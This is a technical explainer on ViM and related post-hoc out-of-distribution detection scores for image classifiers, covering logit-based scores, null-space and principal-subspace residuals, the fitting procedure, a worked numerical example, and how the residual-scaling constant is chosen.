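# Virtual-logit matching (ViM) and other scores that combine feature residuals with logits to detect out-of-distribution inputs

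## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's features and logits

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, so it needs a separate way to reject images that belong to none of them. A common approach leaves the classifier unchanged and computes a score from quantities the network already produces. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed one such score, virtual-logit matching (ViM), which combines the classifier's outputs for the known classes with a measure of how far the network's internal description of the image lies from the region that training images occupy.

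This work is motivated by how easily a classifier can give a confident label to an input unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that confidently labels a photograph of a crab as "clapping", although its training set contains nothing related to crabs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call wrong predictions made with high confidence "silent failures".

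### The task, its measures and its test images

In-distribution (ID) inputs are of the kind the classifier was trained on, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary needs care with photographs, because one picture can show several things. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if no object from any training class appears in it, not even in the background.

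An out-of-distribution (OOD) score assigns each input a number that is higher when the input is more likely to be OOD. A post-hoc score works on a trained classifier without retraining it. To turn the score into a decision, the user computes it for a set of held-out in-distribution images and picks the threshold that accepts 95% of them. This step requires no OOD examples, which is useful because the user can't know in advance which kinds of OOD inputs will appear.

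Two measures summarise how well a score works. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the 95% threshold. A detector with an FPR95 of 40% accepts 95 of every 100 familiar images and 40 of every 100 unfamiliar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Both measures depend only on how the score orders the inputs, so applying a strictly increasing function to the score changes neither.

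Most experiments on ViM and its relatives use ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID data. Researchers call OOD inputs that closely resemble the training classes near-OOD, and the rest far-OOD. Several OOD test sets recur. Textures has 5,640 images of 47 kinds of surface pattern. Wang and colleagues removed four of these kinds, such as "honeycombed", because they coincide with ImageNet classes. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 photographs of plants from 110 species. OpenImage-O, which Wang and colleagues built for their own experiments, has 17,632 images that human labellers picked individually from a broad photograph collection. ImageNet-O is deliberately hard, with 2,000 images that a standard classifier assigned to a known class with high confidence. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each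 image by eye.

In random samples of 400 images from each older set, Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet classes in 20.0% of the reduced Textures set and 20.2% of ImageNet-O, against 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of iNaturalist. Many "striped" textures, for example, are zebras, which are an ImageNet class. A perfect detector would accept those images as in-distribution, so its FPR95 on Textures would still be nearly 20%. Small differences between methods on Textures or ImageNet-O are therefore somewhat suspect.

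### Three scores from the logits

A classifier of the usual design works in two stages. A deep network first turns the image into a feature, a vector x of N numbers. The last linear layer then turns the feature into C logits, one for each class:

l = Wᵀx + b

Here W is an N by C matrix and b is a vector of C constants. Column c of W is the weight vector w_c of class c, so the logit of class c is l_c = w_c · x + b_c. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities p_c = exp(l_c) / Σ_j exp(l_j), where the sum runs over all classes j, so the probabilities add up to one.

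Three simple scores use nothing but these outputs. All three measure familiarity, so their negatives serve as OOD scores.

- Maximum softmax probability: MSP(x) = max p_c
- Maximum logit: MaxLogit(x) = max l_c
- Log-sum-exp score: L(x) = ln Σ exp(l_c)

Hendrycks and Gimpel established MSP as the baseline. They found that the probability is a poor measure of confidence in absolute terms but still tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed MaxLogit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed L(x) in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, where they use its negative and call it "energy".

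The three scores are related by ln MSP(x) = MaxLogit(x) − L(x). Adding the same constant to every logit raises MaxLogit and L by that constant but leaves MSP unchanged, so MSP does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues compare two images using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an L of 11.19. A photograph of a house number, which is OOD, had a confidence of 0.99 but an L of only 7.11. By the same identity, MaxLogit and L are nearly equal whenever the classifier is confident, differing by about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99.

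MSP has a second weakness when there are many classes. A classifier trained on dozens of similar dog breeds may spread its probability over several of them, which lowers MSP even when the dog is familiar. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between MSP and MaxLogit on CIFAR-10, where mean AUROC was 90.08% and 90.22% respectively. With the 365 scene classes of Places365 as ID data, the means were 76.0% for MSP and 85.8% for MaxLogit, though three of the five OOD sets in those averages were synthetic noise or blobs.

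L(x) is not always the best score either. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing MSP with L(x) cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On house numbers, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell by about a point. On Textures, where scores computed from the feature do best, AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

### The principal subspace and the residual

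Suppose that features have only two coordinates, so each training image is a point in the plane, and that these points form a long, thin cloud through the origin along the direction u = (0.8, 0.6). This direction is the first principal component, the direction along which the points' coordinates have the largest mean square. The orthogonal projection of a new point is the point where a perpendicular from it meets the line through the origin along u. The residual is the vector from the projection to the new point.

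The point (4, 3) lies on the line and has no residual. The point (5, 0) is also at distance 5 from the origin, but its projection is (3.2, 2.4), which leaves a residual of (1.8, −2.4) with length 3. Training images would hardly ever produce such a feature.

With N coordinates the construction is the same. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training features, each measured from a chosen origin o. The eigenvectors of XᵀX that belong to the D largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, and the remaining N − D eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix R. The residual of a feature x is R Rᵀ(x − o), and its length is

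r(x) = ‖Rᵀ(x − o)‖

Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of the data, so it ranks directions by variance. Here o need not be the mean, so directions are ranked by the mean square of the data's coordinates measured from o.

Using r(x) as an OOD score assumes that training features stay close to a subspace of fairly low dimension. They never lie exactly in it, so ID images have residuals too, and the score works only to the extent that OOD images have longer ones. Wang and colleagues also point out that the length r(x) does not reflect which class an input resembles, or how closely. The logits supply that information, so combining the two makes sense only if the residual also supplies information that the logits lack.

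### What the logits leave out

The usual argument that logits lose information about features is that adding any vector δ with Wᵀδ = 0 to a feature x leaves the logits unchanged, because Wᵀ(x + δ) + b = Wᵀx + b. These vectors form the null space of the classifier, whose dimension is N minus the rank of W. Since MSP, MaxLogit and L are all functions of the logits, each gives x and x + δ the same value, however long δ is. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for L and concludes that energy-based detectors have built-in blind spots.

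Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, had already built a detector on the same observation. They showed that one can add heavy noise from a null space to an image without changing the network's output. Their score, NuSA, is the length of the feature's projection onto the span of the class weight vectors, divided by the length of the whole feature:

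NuSA(x) = ‖P_W x‖ / ‖x‖

P_W is the projection onto that span, and the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the span. It equals 1 when the feature has no component in the null space, and a low value marks an outlier.

Cook and colleagues used the ratio both as an extra term in the training loss and as a score at test time. Their evidence was limited. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 features with some of the ten classes held out as unknowns. Over the 252 ways of choosing five known classes, NuSA beat several general-purpose outlier detectors but lost to three others, including the distance to the nearest neighbours. The training step is also hard to reconcile with the test, because the loss as printed lowers the ratio for training inputs, while the test rejects inputs with a low ratio.

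Wang and colleagues ran a better test by computing the ratio for BiT, a convolutional network (a design built from local image filters) that others had trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. On Textures, NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.50%, against 81.66% for MaxLogit. For that network and those images, the part of the feature that has no effect on the logits separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The algebra shows only that two features *can* differ without any change in the logits, so experiments are needed to find out whether real OOD images differ from training images in that way.

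Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest why the null space might help detect unfamiliar images. Training rewards features that line up with the class directions, and the network then tends to push unfamiliar images towards those directions too. Changes within the null space do not affect the loss, so the network should behave more like a randomly initialised one there, with features that still reflect what is in the input. This is a conjecture, and there is evidence that the training data still has some influence on features in the null space. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) reports that in classifiers trained on versions of CIFAR with few images for some classes, the rare classes often have more null-space scatter than the common ones. A large null-space component may therefore indicate a rare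 class rather than an unknown one.

### Counting dimensions

How much the argument explains depends on N and C. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has N = 2048, and C = 1000 when ImageNet-1K is the ID data. The rank of W is then at most 1000, so the null space has at least 1048 dimensions, more than half of the feature space, and the argument holds without further assumptions.

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), has N = 768. Its Wᵀ maps 768 feature values to 1,000 logits, and this map is one-to-one if W has rank 768. The null space then contains only the zero vector, and one can recover the feature exactly from the logits: x = (Wᵀ)⁺(l − b), where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Because this transformer has more logits than feature dimensions, Wang and colleagues' explanation for the value of the residual, that Wᵀ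 maps features into a space of lower dimension, does not apply to it. They note, when discussing how to choose D, that such models may have fewer feature dimensions than classes.

Something does get lost in the transformer, but one step later, when a score reduces 1,000 logits to a single number. A small displacement δ of the feature changes L by approximately

(Σ p_c w_c) · δ

which is the inner product of δ with the probability-weighted average of the class vectors. To first order, L responds to one direction out of 768 and is flat along the other 767. MaxLogit depends only on the weight vector of the leading class until another class overtakes it. So r(x) can add to L(x) even where the full list of logits determines r(x) completely. In ResNet-50 both losses occur: L is flat to first order along 2,047 directions, and along at least 1,048 of them it stays exactly flat at any distance.

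Some directions lie between the two cases and affect the logits only slightly. If σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of W, a displacement along the corresponding direction changes L by at most σ times the displacement's length. Zöngür and colleagues found that in many networks this weakest direction is nearly the one that raises all logits equally. Raising all logits equally doesn't change the softmax output, so the training loss provides no incentive to strengthen that direction.

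Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried to remove these blind spots by retraining with an extra layer that shrinks the null space and a penalty that raises the smallest singular value. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this increased average AUROC to 93.12%, from 91.64% for an existing energy-based method. The gain is modest, so either the blind spots caused few of that detector's errors or retraining removed only some of the blind spots.

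### Two subspaces that are easy to confuse

The weights W determine the classifier's null space, while the training features determine the complement of the principal subspace, where the residual lies, so the two spaces need not be equal.

The two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the cloud of training features lie along (0.8, 0.6) as before, and let a two-class classifier have logits x₁ and −x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate. Its null space is the vertical direction. At (4, 3), the logits are 4 and −4 and the residual is zero. Moving up from there to (4, 8) leaves the logits unchanged and produces a residual of length 4. Moving from (4, 3) at right angles to the cloud, to (7, −1), produces a residual of length 5 and changes the logits to 7 and −7, so the classifier becomes more confident even though the feature has left the region of the training data.

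On convolutional networks, the complement of the principal subspace is easy to confuse with the classifier's null space because the two can have the same dimension. Wang and colleagues set D = 1000 for features with more than 1,500 dimensions, so at N = 2048 the complement has 1,048 dimensions, as many as the null space of a full-rank classifier with 1,000 classes. On the transformer, they set D = 512, so the complement has 256 dimensions, while the null space may contain only zero. NuSA would then equal 1 for every image and could not detect unfamiliar inputs, whereas r(x) still varies from image to image.

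Wang and colleagues define the null-space score and the residual score separately, and ViM uses the residual. Later descriptions use these terms less carefully. *NECO* (2023) classes both ViM and NuSA as null-space methods, and uses "null space" for the eigenvectors that ViM leaves out of the principal subspace. *CORE* (2026) uses "residual" for the part of the feature that the classifier discards, which is much closer to what NuSA measures than to r(x). Zöngür and colleagues insist on the distinction. They see no theoretical link between the directions in which training features vary least and those that matter least to the classifier, and they report that networks do not learn to align the two.

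## How ViM computes its score

ViM adds one logit to the classifier's C logits, and this extra logit grows with the feature's distance from the principal subspace. A fitting stage runs once for each trained classifier, and a scoring stage runs for every new image. Fitting does not change the network's weights. It produces an origin o, a matrix R of directions along which training features have only small components, and a scaling constant α.

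### The fitting stage

The first step in fitting ViM is to run K training images through the network and record their features. Wang and colleagues drew K = 200,000 images at random from the 1.28 million in the ImageNet-1K training set.

The next step moves the origin of the feature space to

o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b

where ⁺ again denotes the pseudoinverse. This choice absorbs the constants b, so that each logit becomes a plain inner product, l_c = w_c · (x − o). With one feature and one logit l = 2x + 6, for example, o is −3 and l = 2(x + 3). The identity is exact if the class vectors are linearly independent, which requires C ≤ N. For a transformer with 1,000 classes and 768 feature dimensions, o generally gives only the best fit in the least-squares sense. This causes no error in the logits themselves, because ViM still computes them as Wᵀx + b and uses o only for the residual.

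The third step finds the principal subspace from X, the K by N matrix of training features measured from o. It uses the eigendecomposition

XᵀX = QΛQ⁻¹

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues in decreasing order. Each eigenvalue equals the sum, over all the training images, of the squared coordinate along its eigenvector. A small eigenvalue therefore marks a direction in which training features stay close to o.

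R consists of the columns of Q after the D-th. For ResNet-50 with D = 1000, it is a 2048 by 1048 matrix. The sum of the eigenvalues for these columns, divided by K, is the mean squared residual length of the training images, so this average is known before any image is scored.

The last step computes the constant that converts residual lengths into logits:

α = Σᵢ max_c l_c(xᵢ) / Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

Both sums run over the K training images. With this α, the average virtual logit on those images equals their average maximum logit. The numerator uses each image's largest logit, whether or not it belongs to the correct class, so fitting α requires no class labels.

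### The scoring stage

For a new image, the network computes the feature x and the logits l = Wᵀx + b. ViM subtracts o from x and multiplies the result by Rᵀ to get the N − D coordinates of the residual. The length of this coordinate vector is r(x). ViM does not need to compute the residual vector R Rᵀ(x − o), because multiplying by R would not change the length.

The virtual logit is l₀ = α r(x). ViM appends it to the C ordinary logits and applies softmax to all C + 1 of them. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score:

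s(x) = exp(α r(x)) / (Σ exp(l_c) + exp(α r(x)))

The sum in the denominator runs over the C known classes. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the image is less familiar. It rises when the length of the residual grows and falls when any of the ordinary logits increases.

Wang and colleagues describe the virtual logit as a generalisation of an ordinary one. The logit of class c, measured from o, is the length of the class vector w_c times the signed length of the feature's projection onto it. For the unknown class, a subspace of N − D dimensions replaces the class vector, and α replaces its length. Unlike an ordinary logit, the virtual logit can't be negative (as long as α is positive). Moving a feature away from the principal subspace along a column of R raises the virtual logit by the same amount in either direction.

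### ViM as a weighted sum

A little algebra turns the softmax probability into a simpler score. Since Σ exp(l_c) = exp(L(x)), dividing the numerator and denominator of s by exp(α r(x)) gives

s = 1 / (1 + exp(L(x) − α r(x)))

Therefore 1/s − 1 = exp(L(x) − α r(x)), and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−ln(1/s − 1) = α r(x) − L(x)

The function on the left is strictly increasing in s, because raising s lowers 1/s − 1 and so raises its negative logarithm. The two forms of the score therefore rank images identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. α r(x) − L(x) is the log-odds of the extra class, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of the known classes.

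Liu and colleagues' energy is −L(x), so ViM amounts to the energy plus α times the residual length, a weighted sum of two existing OOD scores. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. Lengthening the residual by one unit always has the same effect as lowering L by α units, regardless of the residual's length or the classifier's confidence. A high enough L can therefore cancel a residual of any length.

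The sum is also the better form to compute. The probability s gets so close to 1 for very unfamiliar images that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 once α r − L exceeds about 17. All images beyond that point would tie, although their values of α r − L still differ. In pseudocode, with one feature per row of F:

```
fit(F, W, b, D):
    o     = -pinv(W.T) @ b
    X     = F - o
    Q     = eigenvectors of X.T @ X, largest eigenvalue first
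    R     = columns of Q after the D-th
    alpha = mean(row_max(F @ W + b)) / mean(row_length(X @ R))
    return o, R, alpha

score(x, W, b, o, R, alpha):
    logits = W.T @ x + b
    r      = length(R.T @ (x - o))
    return alpha * r - logsumexp(logits)
```

The Python library pytorch-ood includes an implementation of ViM, shown in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim*. It follows the same steps and also returns α r − L instead of the probability. Its fitting function accepts class labels for consistency with the library's other detectors but doesn't use them. Unlike the formula, the code limits every logit to the range from −100 to 100 before computing L, to prevent numerical overflow. This would change the score only for a classifier with unusually large logits.

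### A worked example

Suppose that features have three coordinates after the origin shift, and that the classifier has two classes with logits equal to twice the first coordinate and twice the second. Training features vary mostly in the first two coordinates, so with D = 2 the principal subspace is the plane of those coordinates. R then has a single column, (0, 0, 1), and the residual length is the size of the third coordinate. (In this example the residual direction is also the null space of the classifier, which need not be so in a real network.)

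Suppose also that the mean maximum logit over the training images is 8 and their mean residual length is 0.5. The matching constant is then α = 8 / 0.5 = 16.

Input A has the feature (4, 1, 0.4). Its logits are 8 and 2, and its residual length is 0.4, so its virtual logit is 16 × 0.4 = 6.4. The exponentials of the three logits are about 2981.0, 7.4 and 601.8, which add up to 3590.2. The ViM score is 601.8 / 3590.2, or about 0.17. The other form of the score gives the same result. Here L = ln(2981.0 + 7.4) = 8.00, so α r − L = 6.40 − 8.00 = −1.60, and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(1.60)), or about 0.17.

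Input B has the feature (4, 1, 0.8). Only the third coordinate has changed, so the logits are still 8 and 2. The virtual logit doubles to 12.8, its exponential is about 362,200, and the score rises to about 0.99.

Input C has the feature (1.5, 1.5, 0.4). It has the same residual as A, but both of its logits are 3. The exponentials of the known classes add up to 40.2, compared with 601.8 for the virtual class, so the score is 601.8 / 642.0, or about 0.94.

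| Input | Feature | Logits | r | α r | L | α r − L | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0.4) | 8, 2 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 8.00 | −1.60 | 0.17 |
| B | (4, 1, 0.8) | 8, 2 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 8.00 | 4.80 | 0.99 |
| C | (1.5, 1.5, 0.4) | 3, 3 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 3.69 | 2.71 | 0.94 |

ViM ranks B as the least familiar, then C, then A. No score that uses only the logits, including L, can separate A from B, and the residual alone can't separate A from C.

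A weakness of the sum is that a high logit can outweigh a long residual. Doubling B's first coordinate gives the feature (8, 1, 0.8). The residual is still 0.8, well above the training average, but the logits are now 16 and 2. The score becomes 12.8 − 16.0 = −3.2, or about 0.04 as a probability, so ViM now ranks this input as more familiar than A.

### What the extra class adds

The softmax over C + 1 classes is unnecessary for ranking inputs, because α r − L ranks them in the same way, but it does suggest a scale for the residual. Softmax is sensitive to differences between logits, so a virtual logit far below the others would hardly affect the score, and one far above them would determine it alone. It therefore makes sense to scale the residual so that its typical size matches that of the largest real logit.

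The extra class also removes a limitation of ordinary softmax. With k classes, the largest probability can't fall below 1/k, even for pure noise. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) points out this lower limit and mentions a reject option, or (k+1)st class, as one remedy. ViM's extra class has the same role but needs no training, since its logit comes from a formula. ViM therefore doesn't depend on anyone's choice of OOD training examples, but it also can't learn from them if they are available.

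Adding the extra class multiplies the softmax probability p_c of each known class c by 1 − s. In the worked example, the probability of the first class is originally 0.998 for both A and B, and it falls to 0.83 for A and to less than 0.01 for B. The ranking of the known classes does not change, so a system that accepts an image can still give it the classifier's original label.

Wang and colleagues used the new probabilities to measure how familiar an input is. They sorted the ImageNet classes into broad groups using a taxonomy, summed the probabilities within each group, and took the largest sum as the measure. Because the softmax includes the extra class, this measure equals (1 − s) times the largest group sum of the original probabilities. On BiT, AUROC rose from 89.30% with ViM's plain score to 90.16% on iNaturalist, and from 91.54% to 91.92% on OpenImage-O. It fell from 83.87% to 83.43%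 on ImageNet-O and barely changed on Textures. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, no AUROC changed by more than 0.05 points. The group probabilities therefore add little to ViM's plain score, at least with these groups.

### Why a familiar image can score near 0.5

By the definition of α, the average of α r(x) − MaxLogit(x) over the fitting images is exactly zero. A typical familiar image therefore has a virtual logit about as large as its largest real logit, and the softmax gives the virtual class and the top real class similar probabilities. Rejecting images with s above 0.5 would reject a large share of ordinary images, so s is not the probability that an image is OOD.

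The score of such an image is in fact slightly below 0.5, because L exceeds MaxLogit by −ln MSP. If the virtual logit exactly equals the largest real logit, it follows that

s = MSP / (1 + MSP)

When the virtual logit equals the maximum logit, the ViM score is 0.497 for an image with a maximum softmax probability of 0.99 and 0.33 for one with a probability of 0.5. In the worked example, an input at (4, 1, 0.5) has the average maximum logit and the average residual, and scores 0.499.

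Small differences from the average residual change the score a lot. Input A has a residual 20% below the average and scores 0.17. An input at (4, 1, 0.6) has the same logits but a residual 20% above the average, and it scores 0.83. Both inputs could easily be ordinary members of the first class.

There are two further reasons not to treat s as a calibrated probability. First, s depends on the scale of the logits. If the classifier's logits were all twice as large, α would double too, and A's score would fall from 0.17 to 0.04, although the feature and the predicted class would be the same. Second, the probability that an image is OOD depends on how common OOD images are, which ViM does not take into account. Suppose a detector rejects 5% of in-distribution images and 60% of OOD images. If 1% of incoming images are OOD, only about 11% of the rejected images are OOD. If half of incoming images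 are OOD, about 92% of the rejected images are.

The threshold must therefore be set using ID images, at the value of α r − L that 95% of them fall below. If that value were 2.0 in the worked example, the detector would accept A and reject B and C. The equivalent threshold on s would be 0.88, far above 0.5.

These ID images should be separate from the ones used for fitting. The network and the principal subspace have both adapted to the training images, so new images of the same kind will tend to have somewhat lower logits and longer residuals. A threshold set on the training images would therefore be too low and reject more than 5% of ID inputs. Wang and colleagues also advise against choosing any settings on the ID images later used to measure AUROC and FPR95, because a method that overfits those images will look better than it is.

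A threshold chosen for one classifier or one kind of data does not carry over to another. *Geometry over Density* (2026), which studies detection across several kinds of images, aims to use a single threshold everywhere by subtracting the mean score of a small set of ID images from its own score and dividing by their standard deviation. The same step would work for α r − L and would not change the ranking within any one dataset. However, it equalises only the mean and the spread, so a single threshold will still reject different shares of ID images if one dataset has many more of them with unusually high scores than another.

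### The data that fitting requires

ViM needs the classifier's last-layer weights, a sample of training images and a value for D. It uses no OOD images and, unlike the Mahalanobis score, no class labels for the training images. The Mahalanobis score needs labels because it measures a feature's distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how features spread around those means.

The sample can be much smaller than 200,000. *CORE* compares ViM fitted on about 1%, 10% and 100% of the ImageNet training data and averages AUROC over eight OOD datasets:

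| Network | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Swin-B | 89.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Swin-B is another vision transformer. With 1% of the data, about 12,800 images, ViM loses less than one point on each network. Nearest-neighbour distance, which compares a new feature with stored training features, is far more sensitive to sample size. On ViT-B/16, its AUROC falls from 77.8% with all the data to 44.8% with 1%.

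However, K must be well above D. If K is no larger than D, the training features all lie inside a subspace of D dimensions, so every training residual is zero and α is undefined. If K is only slightly larger than D, the subspace fits the sample too closely, so the training residuals are much shorter than those of new familiar images and α is too large. The 1% sample avoids both problems because it has over six times as many images as ResNet-50 has feature dimensions.

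Running the network on the sample takes most of the computation in fitting. Storing 200,000 ResNet-50 features as 32-bit numbers takes about 1.6 GB. A user with less memory can build up XᵀX one batch at a time, which takes only 17 MB for the matrix, and then go through the images a second time to compute α.

### Cost per image

The main extra operation in scoring is the multiplication by Rᵀ, which takes N(N − D) multiplications. For ResNet-50 with D = 1000, this is about 2.15 million, compared with 2.05 million for the last layer. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the two as requiring comparable computation. For ViT-B/16 with D = 512, it is about 0.20 million, roughly a quarter of the last layer's 0.77 million. Both are tiny compared with the billions of multiplications the rest of the network performs per image.

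ViM also needs little memory. R takes 8.6 MB for ResNet-50 and 0.8 MB for ViT-B/16, and o and α add almost nothing. *CORE* stores about 8 MB of class directions for ResNet-50, and its score needs only a few thousand extra multiplications per image. A nearest-neighbour index over the full ImageNet training set takes about 10 GB.

Wang and colleagues timed four scores on the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O, using an ordinary processor and excluding feature extraction. ViM took 1.49 seconds, or less than 0.1 milliseconds per image. KL Matching, which compares the softmax output with a typical output for each class, took 250 seconds, and the Mahalanobis score took 2,135 seconds. The residual alone took 1.70 seconds, longer than ViM, even though ViM also computes the residual, so differences of a few tenths of a second are due to noise or details of the code.

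*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) proposes a score based on a feature's distances to the boundaries between classes, and reports a larger slowdown for ViM. Its timings cover both classifying and scoring an image on a graphics processor. On a small network for CIFAR-10, ViM took 0.70 milliseconds per image against 0.53 for MSP. On a DenseNet for the same dataset, the gap was only 0.08 milliseconds. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, ViM took 9.55 milliseconds against 6.81 for the boundary-based score. The paper attributes the slowdown to ViM's matrix multiplication, but one multiplication about the size of the last layer can hardly add 40% to the running time of ResNet-50. Moving data between processors or unoptimised code seems a likelier cause.

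## The constant that scales the residual to the logits

ViM ranks images by α r(x) − L(x), which *Augmenting Softmax Information* (2022) describes as a linear combination of the energy and the residual. The rule for choosing α distinguishes ViM from other weighted sums of the same two scores.

### Why the residual needs a scale

Wang and colleagues introduced α to keep small residuals from being buried in the noise of the logits.

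Suppose maximum logits average 8 and vary by about 2 from image to image, while residual lengths average 0.5 and vary by about 0.1. Without scaling, the score is r − L. An unusually long residual raises the score by a few tenths, while ordinary variation in L moves it up or down by about 2, so the score ranks images almost as −L alone would.

If the same network instead had features 100 times as long and last-layer weights 1/100 as large, its logits would be the same, but its residuals would vary by about 10, and r − L would rank images almost entirely by the residual. A fixed α would thus give different rankings for two networks that classify every image identically. ViM avoids this because it divides by the mean residual length when computing α. When residuals grow by a factor of 100, α shrinks by the same factor, and α r doesn't change.

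Other ratios would have this property too, so it doesn't explain why ViM matches the means. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the features and the logits equal importance because the OOD data isn't known in advance, and they do this by matching the means on the training images.

### Multiplying α by a factor

Wang and colleagues tested this choice by multiplying α by a range of factors on BiT and ViT-B/16. Larger factors give the residual more weight relative to the logits. At zero only L remains, and at very large factors the residual alone determines the ranking. They concluded that the unchanged α was the best overall choice for both networks. They add that α is easy to tune for some kinds of OOD data, but that it is hard to improve the results on all test sets at once.

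Results on BiT suggest that a larger α should suit Textures and a smaller one iNaturalist. The residual alone reached an AUROC of 97.66% on Textures, against 81.09% for L, but only 76.76% on iNaturalist, against 84.47% for L. The mean residual length was also greater on Textures, at 8.16, than on iNaturalist, at 4.65.

Two networks are a small sample, and later results are less favourable to leaving the constant unchanged. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ViM and L on 26 ImageNet classifiers with NINCO as the OOD data, which amounts to comparing α multiplied by one with α multiplied by zero. L alone had the lower FPR95, averaged over NINCO's 64 classes, on 7 of the 26. Three of those differences were below two points, but on an EfficientNet pretrained on a much larger image collection, FPR95 was 61.5% for L and 89.2% for ViM. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the figures were 89.1%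 for L and 65.4% for ViM. ViM gives the residual its full weight in both cases because it sets α by matching means on in-distribution data alone.

Müller and Hein (2024) report more networks on which the residual did not help in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*. They evaluated 296 vision transformers, and ViM did not improve on logit-only scores for those that were pretrained to match images with text (CLIP) and then fine-tuned to classify ImageNet. CLIP pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two similarly trained classifiers and found that ViM's FPR95 was 13 to 14 points lower than L's. The details of fine-tuning probably matter as well.

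### Equal means and equal influence

A ranking depends only on differences between images, so the mean of a term doesn't affect it. If the residuals average 0.5 and the maximum logits average 8, adding 7.5 to every residual would match the means without changing the ranking by r − L. Multiplying the residuals by 16 would also match the means, and it changes the ranking only because it multiplies the residuals' variation too.

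The influence of each term therefore depends on its spread. The standard deviation of the virtual logit is α times that of r, and substituting the definition of α gives

α sd(r) / sd(L) = [sd(r) / mean(r)] / [sd(L) / mean(MaxLogit)]

The two terms have equal spread only if the spread of r divided by its mean equals the spread of L divided by the mean maximum logit. ViM does not ensure this.

A constructed example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that L and the residual r are independent and normally distributed. On ID images, L has mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and r has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. On OOD images, the mean of L is 4 lower and the mean of r is 1 higher, but the standard deviations are the same. If the mean maximum logit is also about 20, then α = 20 / 5 = 4. On ID images, the virtual logit then has the same mean as L but a standard deviation of only 2, half that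 of L.

For normal scores with the same spread on ID and OOD images, AUROC = Φ(d / √2). Here d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α r − L in this example,

d = (α + 4) / √(0.25 α² + 16)

| Score | α | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L alone | 0 | 76% | 74% |
| ViM | 4 | 90% | 44% |
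| Sum of standardised scores | 8 | 93% | 32% |
| Best weighted sum | 16 | 94% | 28% |
| Residual alone | no L term | 92% | 36% |

ViM does worse here than the residual alone because it gives L too much weight. L does carry useful information that the residual lacks, and ViM would outperform the residual alone with any α above 6.

Standardising a score means subtracting its ID mean and dividing by its ID standard deviation. Adding the standardised residual to the negative of the standardised L gives the same ranking as setting α to sd(L) / sd(r), which is 8 here. This needs no more data than ViM does, and *CORE* joins its own two scores by standardising them. (Scores that multiply their two parts need no matching constant, because a constant factor does not change the ranking of a product.)

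The best weights are proportional to each score's mean shift divided by its variance. That gives 1 / 0.25 = 4 for the residual and 4 / 16 = 0.25 for L, a ratio of 16. Computing these weights requires the mean shifts, which can't be measured without OOD data. Standardising gives the best weights only if both scores shift by the same number of standard deviations, but in the example the residual shifts by two and L by one.

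Independence between r and L is also a strong assumption. Multiplying a feature by a constant changes both the length of its residual and the size of its logits, so r and L may rise together among familiar images. Subtracting one from the other then cancels some of the variation they share. If their correlation were 0.5 in the example, ViM's AUROC would be 95% instead of 90%.

### How much better weights could gain

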